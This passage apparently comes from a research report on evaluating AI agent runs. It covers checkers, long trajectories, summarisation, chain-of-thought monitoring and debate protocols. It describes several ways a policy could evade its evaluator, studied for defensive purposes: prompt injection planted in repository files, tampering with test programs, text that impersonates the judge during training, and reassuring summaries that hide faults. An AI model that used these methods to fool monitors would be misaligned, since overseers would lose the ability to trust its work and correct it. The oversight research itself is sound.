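The checkers were not reliable at first. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with an AI evaluator's. They traced 76 disagreements to faults in the checkers and repaired 68 of them. The repairs raised the checkers' agreement with the human annotators from 85.2% to 94.1%. The AI judge's agreement was 79%, so the checkers' lead was much smaller before the repairs. The researchers also excluded 17 tasks that no program could fully check, including some that depended on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined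 two boxes. The 113 out of 120 therefore comes from tasks chosen because a program can check them.

When the record and the final state disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for which to believe. *Veritas* (2026), which generates verifiers for agent tasks, gives priority to the state. If comparing the state before and after the run shows an unmet requirement, nothing the agent did or wrote can reverse that verdict. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) attaches a source to every claim about a run. A program compares a stored number directly with the claimed one, and a separate model call checks claims that need interpretation. If the evaluator cannot retrieve a source for the claim that the agent emailed a report, it rejects the claim. This rule is cautious because the email may have been sent without leaving a trace the evaluator can reach.

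Giving an evaluator more of the policy's data can also make it worse. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), AI judges of generated videos used the production log even for requirements that could only be checked in the picture. The paper proposes choosing the evidence by the type of requirement. For example, the log can show how many frames the agent requested, but the judge has to look at the video to see whether the scene is right.

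### Where tools mislead the evaluator

Every check takes time and compute, and can go wrong. You et al. point out that an agentic judge may test the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a result. Its verdict may then look better supported than it is. In AJ-Bench, raising the limit on interactions improved DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, especially when the limit was small. But giving judges both screenshots and a text description of the screen did not always help, and for Word documents screenshots alone worked best.

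Access also exposes the evaluator to manipulation by the policy. An evaluator that opens the repository reads files that the policy may have written, and those files could contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction. For example, the policy could leave a note that reviewers have already approved the change.

A live environment may change after the run. Web pages disappear and databases receive new orders, so a correct answer can look wrong an hour later. Shi and colleagues excluded web tasks with fast-changing information and restored final states by replay. Outside a benchmark, a company would need to save a copy of the environment as soon as the run ends. Some checks are also unsafe to run on the real system, such as running the billing script, which could send customers their invoices twice. A sandbox, an isolated copy of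 the system, avoids this but may leave out the service that would have failed.

The policy may also have built or altered the tools that the evaluator uses. Suppose the coding agent wrote a script that sorts the old and new exports before comparing them. This would be reasonable if only the contents mattered. An evaluator that reuses the script will find that the files match and miss the change in order, even though the agent intended no deception. A dishonest agent could do the same on purpose, or edit the program that runs the tests.

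The evaluator can guard against tampering by starting from a copy of the repository made before the run, applying only the submitted change and using its own tools. But if its tools have the same bug as the policy's, both will get the same wrong result. For important checks, the evaluator should use a different method from the policy's.

### Which flaws each kind of access reveals

In the export example, each addition to what the evaluator can use brings new flaws within reach:

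| What the evaluator can use | What it can now find | What it still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The task description and the 140-line change | Mistakes within those lines, such as skipping the last record | The billing script |
| The whole repository, to read | The billing script's reliance on the old order | Whether the new export is really faster |
| A sandbox in which to run the code | Slow cases, crashes and the new order of the output | Failures that only real records cause, such as a customer with no billing date |
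| A read-only copy of the real database | Those failures | Anything the agent changed outside the code |
| Files, settings and databases from before and after the run | An index that the agent added to the test database by hand, without which the new export is slow | Effects on systems that the company did not copy |

An evaluator that runs the code can see the new order, but may not realize that it matters until it reads the billing script. It might also need to know whether the company still uses that script, or whether someone asked for the new order. Trębacz said that a reviewer will always lack some context, such as the developer's intentions. If nobody wrote down what the company wanted, the evaluator has to ask or guess.

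## How can an evaluator judge a run that is too long to read?

The coding agent's trajectory includes the agent reading the billing script, so an evaluator with the whole trajectory could in principle catch the mistake. But the trajectory may be too long for the evaluator's context window. Suppose that over five hours the agent opened 200 files of about 4,000 tokens each, its tests printed 400,000 tokens, and its reasoning and messages came to 300,000. The trajectory would then be 1.5 million tokens long, and the context window may hold 200,000.

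Like the evaluator, the agent never had the whole run in its context window at once. As the window filled, the scaffold deleted old tool results or replaced them with short notes, and sub-agents did some of the reading in their own windows. An agent can work this way because each action depends on only a little of what came before, but the evaluator doesn't know in advance which parts of the run it will need.

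### What a partial reading can catch

If a flaw sits at a random point in the record, an evaluator that reads 200,000 tokens has a 13% chance of seeing it. Many flaws are harder to find because they show only when two passages are compared. Nothing is wrong with the billing script, and the new export code looks fine on its own, so the evaluator has to see both. If they fall at unrelated points, the chance of that is under 2% (13% of 13%).

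Eight copies of the evaluator could split the whole record and read 187,500 tokens each, but the same copy would see both the script and the change only 12.5% of the time. To guarantee that some copy sees both, the developer could cut the record into 15 blocks of 100,000 tokens and have a copy read each pair of blocks together. That takes 105 readings and 21 million tokens, 14 times the length of the record, and it could still miss a flaw spread over three passages.

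Alternatively, one evaluator could read the eight pieces in order and carry notes from each to the next. A detail from the first passage then has to stay in the notes until the evaluator reaches the second, through as many as seven rewrites. If each rewrite keeps the detail 90% of the time, the evaluator can connect the two passages in 77% of cases, but if each keeps it half the time, that falls to 31%. The lower figure may be more realistic for the billing script, because nothing has gone wrong yet when the evaluator reads it, so the evaluator has no reason to note the order of the records.

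### Accuracy on longer runs

Evaluators do worse on long runs even when they can read them in full. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge each step of an agent's work. On the longest quarter of runs in each of its data sets, accuracy at judging steps was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points lower, and accuracy at finding the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points lower. Models often missed errors that were small or buried in long text. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering did nearly as well on long runs, while the version without reasoning did much worse.

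Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had three kinds of evaluator choose the better of two runs at the same task. All three did much worse on long runs, though no run in the benchmark had more than 64 turns.

Longer runs tend to come from harder tasks, so these results mix the effects of length and difficulty. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) helps to separate them because it tests judges on long documents with two candidate responses instead of agent runs. GPT-5.6 picked the better response about 81% of the time at every length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A judge with 4 billion parameters fell from 78% to 44%, though the last figure is based on only nine items. This suggests that length alone need not hurt a strong model in that range. Agent runs may be hard to judge more because of their content, since one wrong step is difficult to spot among many ordinary ones.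 *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* supports this explanation. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol judged an agent's work almost perfectly, but its judgements became only a weak signal when the pieces were eight times as large.

### Shortening the record

The crudest way to fit a record into the context window is to keep the start and the end and cut the middle. The evaluator still has the task description, the agent's plan, the final change and the last test results. But it doesn't see the second hour, when the agent opened the billing script, so the agent appears to have understood its task and finished with passing tests.

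Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a more careful method called LiteTrajEval. It shortens every run to 50,000 characters and then makes a single call to a judge:

1. A program lists the steps of the run and marks each as normal, a warning or an error. It applies rules that a language model wrote beforehand from earlier runs.
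2. The program rewrites tool results in a more compact format and replaces text that repeats an earlier step with a short reference.
3. If the record is still too long, the program shortens the longest results, starting with normal steps, then warnings, then errors. Within a result, it keeps the passages most similar to the task and to the step's input.
4. The judge reads what is left, names the steps where the run failed and explains why.

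The researchers tried this on 73 failed runs in which people had marked the failures. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, LiteTrajEval reported a failure in 69 runs, compared with 68 for AgentRx, a method that calls the model several times per run. LiteTrajEval was better at locating the failures. On one set of tasks, it pointed to a step no more than three away from the marked failure in 64 of 77 cases, compared with 35 for AgentRx. Evaluating all 73 runs cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx.

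The test could not measure false alarms, because every run in it had failed. A judge that always reported a failure would have had a perfect detection rate. The runs were also fairly short, averaging about 83,000 characters in one set and 36,000 in the other, so the budget often removed little or nothing. LiteTrajEval would have to remove more than 99% of a record of 1.5 million tokens, which is about 6 million characters. Phan and colleagues warn that harsh truncation can break the causal chain that a judge needs.

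In the export example, reading the billing script was a normal step with no error, so the script's contents would be among the first things the program cuts. It might keep the line that calls the export, which resembles the task, and drop the lines that rely on the order of the records.

A language model can instead describe each step in words. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, used this method to judge agents that operate a phone. For each step, a model looked at the screen before the action, the action itself and the screen afterwards, and wrote a description. A judge then read all the descriptions, together with the first and last screens, and decided whether the agent had reached its goal. On a balanced test set, the judges made these errors:

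| Judge | Accuracy | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 10% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned on about 9,000 runs | 87% | 8% | 21% |

The tasks were short (a typical goal in the accompanying training data takes a person about nine steps), so the judge had few descriptions to read and could see how the run ended. Sun and colleagues did not measure how much information the descriptions left out. If the agent opened the billing script, the description would probably say so.

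### Judging piece by piece

Dividing a run keeps the original text but separates passages that belong together. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), by the CodeArts Model Team, presents a method called STITCH for choosing which agent runs to train on. Its trajectory analysis works like this:

1. Cut the run only at safe points, such as just after a tool result, and never between a tool call and its result.
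2. Give a model the first piece. It divides the piece into sub-tasks, scores each from 1 to 10, and writes a short memory of the current state.
3. Give the model the next piece together with that memory, and repeat until the end.
4. Merge the results by having a model read the list of scored sub-tasks and judge the whole run, including whether the strategy was coherent, whether the agent finished and whether it went round in loops.

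The evidence that this works is indirect, because the paper reports how models performed after training on the filtered runs but not how often the analysis judged a run correctly. A 30-billion-parameter model solved 26.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after ordinary training on selected runs, and 43.4% after training on runs that STITCH had filtered. Models above 200 billion parameters gained 2 points or less over their untrained versions. STITCH also runs a statistical screen before the piecewise analysis, so the gains can't be credited to either part alone.

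In the export example, merging is the weak point. An early piece would contain a sub-task such as "read the reporting and billing scripts", and a late piece would contain "rewrote the export and passed the tests". Both deserve good scores. The model in step 4 would receive those two scores with nothing to connect them, unless the memory happened to include the detail about record order.

The smallest useful piece is a single step. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, had open-weight models judge every step of agents' runs in customer service and data analysis. For each step, the judge saw what the agent had seen at that point and what it did next, but nothing that came later. Experienced data scientists then reviewed the steps that the judges had flagged:

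| Judge | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 250 | 112 | 68 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 157 | 109 | 187 |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 148 | 68 | 32 |

Judging at high effort caught more real errors than judging at low effort and raised about a third as many false flags. Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge agreed with the reviewers about 88% of the time on where errors were and 65% of the time on why they were errors. Pooling all their counts gives somewhat lower figures for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 84% and 58%. The reviewers did not look for errors in steps that no judge had flagged, so the study measures how often a flag is right but not how many errors the judges missed.

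Judging each step with its history would mean reading 30 million tokens if the coding agent took 300 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens in view, which is 20 times the length of the record. If the scaffold had dropped the billing script from the agent's context by the time the agent rewrote the export, a judge that sees only what the agent saw would not have the script either. A judge of one step also cannot know what the agent will later fail to do. The *Counsel* prompt tells the judge to assume that an agent will do what it has said it will, except at the final step.

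### One pass over the whole run

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia chose the opposite design after trying the others. They needed a judge for agents that operate a computer, with an average of 55 steps per run and nine subgoals per task. The judge had to determine which subgoal each step served, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

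Their initial design asked the judge about every subgoal at every step, which took about 500 calls for an average run, not counting follow-up questions. They then asked about one step at a time and told the judge which subgoals earlier steps had served. This cut the number of calls to about 55, but the calls had to run in sequence, which was slow. The judge was also mostly reusing information from its previous calls, so they put the entire run, with all the screenshots, into one request.

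A typical request contained about 145,000 tokens. The score below is how often the judge and the human annotator agreed on whether the agent had completed a subgoal. Two people working independently agreed on 95.6% of subgoals.

| Judge | Reasoning effort | Agreement on subgoals | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 83.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 92.9% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 94.1% | $0.82 |
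| GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model | Maximum | 91.2% | $0.05 |

Most of the cost of evaluating a run comes from reading it, so adding a lot of thinking raises the cost by about a third. By comparison, human annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each run.

The agents had completed about two thirds of the subgoals, so a judge that marked everything as complete would also have scored about 65%. The judge was much weaker on questions that call for interpretation. On whether a subgoal was feasible, its F1, averaged over the two answers, was 61.9, against 91.6 for people. The judge also had a list of exactly what to look for, which an evaluator searching for an unknown side effect does not have.

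An evaluator can read a run in one pass only if the run fits in a single request. The Nvidia team's requests could reach 500 megabytes, and of the models they tried, only the GPT-5.6 family accepted requests that large. The export record is ten times as long as their typical request.

### Searching the record

An evaluator can also treat the record as a set of files and open only the parts it chooses. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving the judge the whole run. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of closely related instructions on a computer, with a median of 121 steps. Swapping the recordings within a pair produced runs that look competent but do not satisfy the instruction. In one, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then successfully recolouring and exporting it.

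The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on good runs and on bad ones, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results on the harder part of the benchmark:

| Judge | Whole run in one request | Searching the run with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |

When given the whole run, GPT-5.5 accepted 56% of good runs and 19% of bad ones. With search, it accepted 72% and 10%. Its acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a run was good by about 7 with search, compared with about 3 without it. Qwen, a much smaller model, did worse with search, possibly because it is worse at choosing which screenshots to open, though the two set-ups also processed images differently.

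Search works well for flaws that span two distant passages, if the evaluator can tell from one of them what to look for. If the evaluator notices that the new export changes the order of the records, it can search the trajectory for every file the agent opened that uses the export, and the billing script will be among them. If it notices nothing odd in the change, it has no reason to search. It could run the same search on the repository, but the trajectory also shows whether the agent had read the script and knew of the conflict.

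### When the policy's model writes the summary

Every method of shortening a record determines what the evaluator will see. Often the policy's own model chooses what to keep, because the scaffold prompts it to write notes as its context window fills and to summarize its work at the end. A developer who saves only the compacted history therefore has the policy's account of the run without the full record.

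This can go wrong without any deception. In the third hour, the coding agent might have summarized its reading as "reviewed the billing and reporting scripts, no changes needed". That was true when it wrote the line, since it had not yet changed the order of the records. An evaluator cannot recover the conflict from that line, however long it thinks.

If the summariser is a fresh copy of the policy's model, it has no stake in the result, but it judges what matters in the same way. If the model missed the significance of the record order while working, a copy may miss it while summarising. A policy could also hide something by filling its messages with reassuring descriptions for the summariser to repeat.

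Information lost in a summary limits the evaluator, just as missing tools do. If the summary omits the decisive evidence in 30% of flawed runs, the evaluator's acceptance can multiply the odds that a run is good by at most 3.3. To raise that limit, the developer can store the raw record where the policy can't edit it and have the evaluator write its own notes in answer to fixed questions, such as "Which files use the changed code's output, and what must be true of that output for them to work?" Each note should include a step number so that the evaluator can find the original step in the record.

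### Paired discrimination

To test whether an evaluator can still detect faults from a shortened record, developers usually plant faults in good runs and measure its recall, the share of planted faults it flags. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading this test can be.

One experiment used a simulated customer-support desk, where a script follows the correct procedure every time. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, pays or escalates, and replies. To create each faulty run, a program made one change to a correct run and replayed it. This produced 300 faulty runs of six types to compare with 100 clean ones. Four of the types, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, leave the final reply unchanged.

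A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Its recall ranged from 34% to 76% on the four fault types that left the reply unchanged, but it can't have detected these faults, because its input was the same as for the clean run. It flagged some ordinary replies whether or not the run had a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, so it also flagged such refunds when the eligibility check was missing.

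The remedy is to compare each faulty run with its "clean parent", the correct run from which the program made it:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

The judge that saw only replies had a paired discrimination of zero on all four types. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1.

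The two judges differed in their instructions as well as in what they saw, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations. These are the figures for the same four types of fault:

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | 0 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

No instruction helped a judge that wasn't given the steps. A judge that was given them but attended only to the reply missed many of the faults that had not affected the payment, such as looking up the policy for a product that didn't exist.

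He ran this second experiment on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and the reply-only judge's recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%. The model and prompt were unchanged, and paired discrimination was still zero. A developer who tracked only recall would have thought the detector had become much worse, when it had never worked. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, had 99% recall because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

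A judge that checks each step can still miss invented claims in the final reply. One type of fault adds an invented promise to the end, such as a claim, unsupported by the record, to have cancelled a subscription. Of four such sentences, the step-checking judge always caught one, an offer of a voucher, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking the majority of three verdicts tripled the time and brought no measurable gain.

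The perfect score on planted faults also did not carry over to real ones. Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model work as the support agent in 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13. As the step-checking judge, the model flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47. In all seven cases it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped there, and replied as if the matter were settled. Mohammadi treats this result as only descriptive, because the same model was both agent and judge and the checker can't detect two of the six types of fault. Still, the judge missed more than half of the agent's known faults even though it had the same weights as the agent and could see the full record.

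The support runs are only about six steps long, so none of these failures comes from length. They show what happens when the evaluator sees the policy's account instead of its actions, as it does after heavy summarising. A developer can apply the same test to any shortening method by planting a fault, shortening both the faulty run and its clean parent, and checking whether the two records still differ, since no judge can tell identical records apart.

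### Preferring the longer run

A run with many steps can look thorough. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two runs whether or not the extra steps add anything. It proposes measuring this bias by adding redundant, repeated steps to a correct run and finding the share of cases in which the judge prefers the padded version, which is worse by construction.

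KC reports results only for written answers padded with repeated sentences, not for agent runs. One judge with 7 billion parameters preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi comparisons (25%). *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated filler from real completeness in single answers. It found that Claude tended to mark filler down and recognised 96% of the time that a complete answer was better than a truncated one. Strong judges may therefore have little bias towards padding in single answers.

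Agent runs could be harder to judge, because redundant steps look like diligence. An agent that runs the same passing test five times appears careful, and the judge has to notice that the four repeats added nothing. The first stage of STITCH guards against this with fixed limits. It caps the credit a run can earn for the amount of code it writes and deducts points once the number of turns passes an optimal range.

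Padding can also make an unbiased judge miss a fault. Under a fixed token budget, each added token displaces another, so repeated test logs could push out the one tool result that shows the fault. LiteTrajEval removes exact and near-exact repeats, but it would miss padding that a policy had reworded. To measure the effect, a developer can add harmless steps to both a faulty run and its clean parent, then recompute the paired discrimination. If it falls as the padding grows, the padding is obscuring the fault in the record the judge reads.

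## Can the policy hand over its work so that the evaluator need not repeat it?

An evaluator that starts from nothing has to rediscover whatever the policy found while it worked. Christiano described a way to avoid this when an agent is looking for ways to fool its overseer. The agent needs only one trick, and there are too many possible tricks for the overseer to prepare for them all. If the overseer can watch the agent think, it learns which trick the agent has chosen and can concentrate on that one. Christiano wanted the overseer to have this access in addition to being smarter than the agent.

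In the earlier example of 10,000 unusual arguments, an evaluator that searched afresh would have to follow about 300,000 lines of thought for a 95% chance of reaching the argument behind the policy's plan. With the policy's record, it would have to read only the 300 that the policy followed.

In the export example, the agent's reasoning and messages made up 300,000 of the record's 1.5 million tokens. An evaluator could read those first and open a tool result only when something in the reasoning seems worth checking. If the agent wrote in the second hour that the billing script relies on the order of the records, the evaluator would only have to compare that remark with the final change.

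### Reading the policy's reasoning

Before they act or answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning in more or less ordinary language. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper from OpenAI, measured how much an evaluator can learn from it. They call a policy monitorable to the extent that an evaluator can predict some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. They used 13 tests, built in three ways:

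- Some change one thing about the task, for example by adding a hint that a professor favours answer D. The evaluator has to say whether the change influenced the policy.
- Some use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the answer. The evaluator has to find evidence that the policy took one of them.
- Some use tasks whose outcome reveals what the policy did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the policy must have tampered with something, and the evaluator has to notice.

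In most comparisons the evaluator was GPT-5 Thinking at high effort. It saw only the chain of thought, or only the tool calls, their results and the final answer, or everything. The score is

g-mean² = share of positive cases flagged × share of negative cases cleared

Suppose a policy cheats in 50 of 200 runs. An evaluator that flags 40 of the 50 and clears 135 of the other 150 scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the share of cheating runs it flags times the share of other runs it clears. An evaluator that tosses a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags every run scores 0. The score doesn't depend on how often the policy cheats, so a developer can use it to compare policies that cheat at different rates. F1 does depend on the cheating rate. An evaluator that is right 99% of the time on both kinds of run has an F1 of 0.99 if half the runs involve cheating, but 0.66 if one in 100 does.

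Hints need a more elaborate score, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint changed. Suppose the policy picks answer D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must explain at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers, and an evaluator gets full marks for flagging that share. This is lenient because the true share can be higher. If the policy follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four answers, the hint explains 94% of the D answers, so an evaluator could miss a quarter of the answers the hint explains without losing marks.

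An evaluator that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the actions and answer, at every level of effort, and seeing everything was generally best. Policies that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor, though it used more inference compute. Guan and colleagues call the small loss of capability from switching to the smaller model a monitorability tax.

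The evaluator's own budget mattered too. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), its summary of the work, OpenAI reports that evaluators that were larger or reasoned for longer did better at monitoring the same GPT-5 Thinking policy. The much weaker o4-mini gained more from each increase in reasoning effort when it could read the policy's chain of thought than when it saw only actions. An evaluator that stops improving with extra reasoning may therefore improve again if it is given better material.

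The evaluator can also question the policy after it has finished. The researchers kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the policy's context and asked, for example, "Did you do something sketchy?" The policy reasoned again before replying, and the evaluator read that new reasoning. This improved monitoring, especially for policies that had reasoned little the first time, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The benefit was smaller when the evaluator saw only the reply, so policies evidently revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies.

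These results are preliminary, but follow-up questions suit an evaluator with a small budget because a developer asks them only when a run needs a closer look. The policy can also draw on material already in its context to answer them. The company in the export example could ask the agent which of the files it opened depend on the export's output, and a short answer would direct the evaluator to the billing script. This works only while the script, or a note about it, is still in the agent's context.

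Two features of the study limit how far its results generalize. All the evaluators were OpenAI models, which may read the reasoning of other OpenAI models unusually well. The tests also asked about properties such as cheating or the influence of a hint, which is a different task from judging whether work is correct. If a policy makes a mistake without noticing, its reasoning will contain the mistake but probably no sign of doubt, so the evaluator still has to find the mistake.

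Giving the evaluator more material can also mislead it. While monitoring their own training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which the policy's final answer contained text that fooled the evaluator and seemed designed to fool a reward model. A chain of thought is useful partly because the policy writes it to solve the task, not to persuade anyone. An explanation written for the evaluator lacks that advantage, so proposals that rely on such explanations usually add a second AI system to challenge the explanations.

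### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out what such an opponent can guarantee. Under the early theory, an honest debater might be able to win only by trying every possible answer. The new protocols limit the computation of the honest side and the judge but not that of the dishonest side. Let T be the number of steps it takes to solve the problem without having to convince anyone:

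| Participant | What it does | Computation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Writes out a correct argument, or finds the faulty step in a wrong one | Roughly T log T steps |
| Dishonest debater | Anything | Unlimited |
| Verifier | Checks the disputed step | A fixed number of human judgements, and reading time that barely grows with T |

"Doubly-efficient" refers to the limits on the honest debater and the verifier. For a problem of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest side does perhaps 20 times the work of solving the problem, give or take a constant factor. In the simplest protocol, the debate runs as follows:

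1. Debater A writes out every step of its work, ending with its answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier steps on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads only those steps. If the disputed step follows from the others, A wins. If it doesn't, B wins.

If A is honest, every step is correct, and B loses whichever step it names. If A's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and an honest B can find it by doing the work itself and comparing the steps. A person therefore checks only one step of an argument that may be a million steps long.

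This arrangement saves the human's time, but B may have to go through the whole argument. B does not have to repeat the search that came before it. In the version where A has to find a solution itself, A hands over the solution with an argument that it is right, and T counts only the steps needed to check that argument. A policy might try 1,000 plans and submit one, and the critic would check only that one. If checking the argument takes 1% as much work as the search, a critic with a few per cent of the policy's compute might manage. If the argument has to cover everything the policy did, the critic needs at least as much compute as the policy.

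People disagree about many steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgements that vary. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and A leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. A must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If B challenges that estimate, people judge the study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

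The guarantee now depends on a number K, which measures how much small shifts in individual judgements can change the conclusion. If the question is what share of a population would say yes, K is about 1, because a small error in each person's answer causes an equally small error in the average. If the question is whether the number of people saying yes is odd, a single error reverses the answer and K can be as large as T. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves little or nothing when K is large.

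Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires a fixed number of roughly 20 million sampled judgements of the challenged step, because it has to detect an error of about one part in 600 in A's stated probability. The proof makes no attempt to reduce its constants, and a real debate could accept a much rougher check. Still, the theorem shows only that the human effort stops growing with the length of the work, not that the amount required is practical.

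Several assumptions support the guarantee:

- The problem must have a written argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. This also excludes obfuscated arguments, where the honest side can't locate the error.
- Both debaters must be able to predict accurately how people would judge any step.
- People's judgements must be sound, since the debate can only reproduce them.
- Training must succeed in producing debaters that play well. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists and leaves open whether a model will learn it.

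The last assumption matters most after training, when no person takes part. A's answer then stands unless B objects, so a flawed answer is rejected only if B can find the flaw.

### Debate with real models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether an opponent helps in practice. The policy answered programming and logic problems, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic could agree with the answer if it thought it correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the policy defend its answer without a critic, which is called consultancy.

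The score below is the average of two F1 figures, one for recognising right answers and one for recognising wrong ones. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the answer itself.

| Policy and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
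| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to test. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

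Where debate helped, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points without making the judge reject many more correct answers. The judge's score was also within three points of the critic's. A weak judge could apparently benefit from the critic's ability but add little to it, so the quality of oversight depended on the critic, which was a copy of the policy. All five policy models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, but that advantage didn't predict where debate would help.

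One independent critique gave the judge nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so the procedure needs fairly little compute. On code, adding a second advocate for the policy's side did not close the gap with debate, so the gain came from the critic's independence and not just from extra compute. Elasky and colleagues caution that they tested only five pairings, and that the three successful ones also involved the most capable models.

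Debate has a different effect when a developer trains on the judge's verdicts, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) Without a critic, the policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

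The peak rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, while training against the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. But debate took more training steps, partly because only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter. The two roles may also interfere with each other when they share weights, and separate weights would double the memory.

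Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favoured. Capping critiques at 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the judge was weakened by having no private reasoning, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the policy reply to the critic made up for much of this weakness. This finding doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues, who measured single verdicts without training on them.

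Human judges may respond to debate differently from AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but was about 50% after people heard a single adviser. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%.

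Results for AI judges were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not statistically significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger AI judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. They still scored far higher than the people, who reached 57.6%, not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

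Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Sonnet may have been following its instructions rather than being mistaken in the way a person is. The study is a good reason to test an AI judge before relying on debate, but it is weak evidence that AI judges in general can't correct themselves.

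### What the policy cannot hand over

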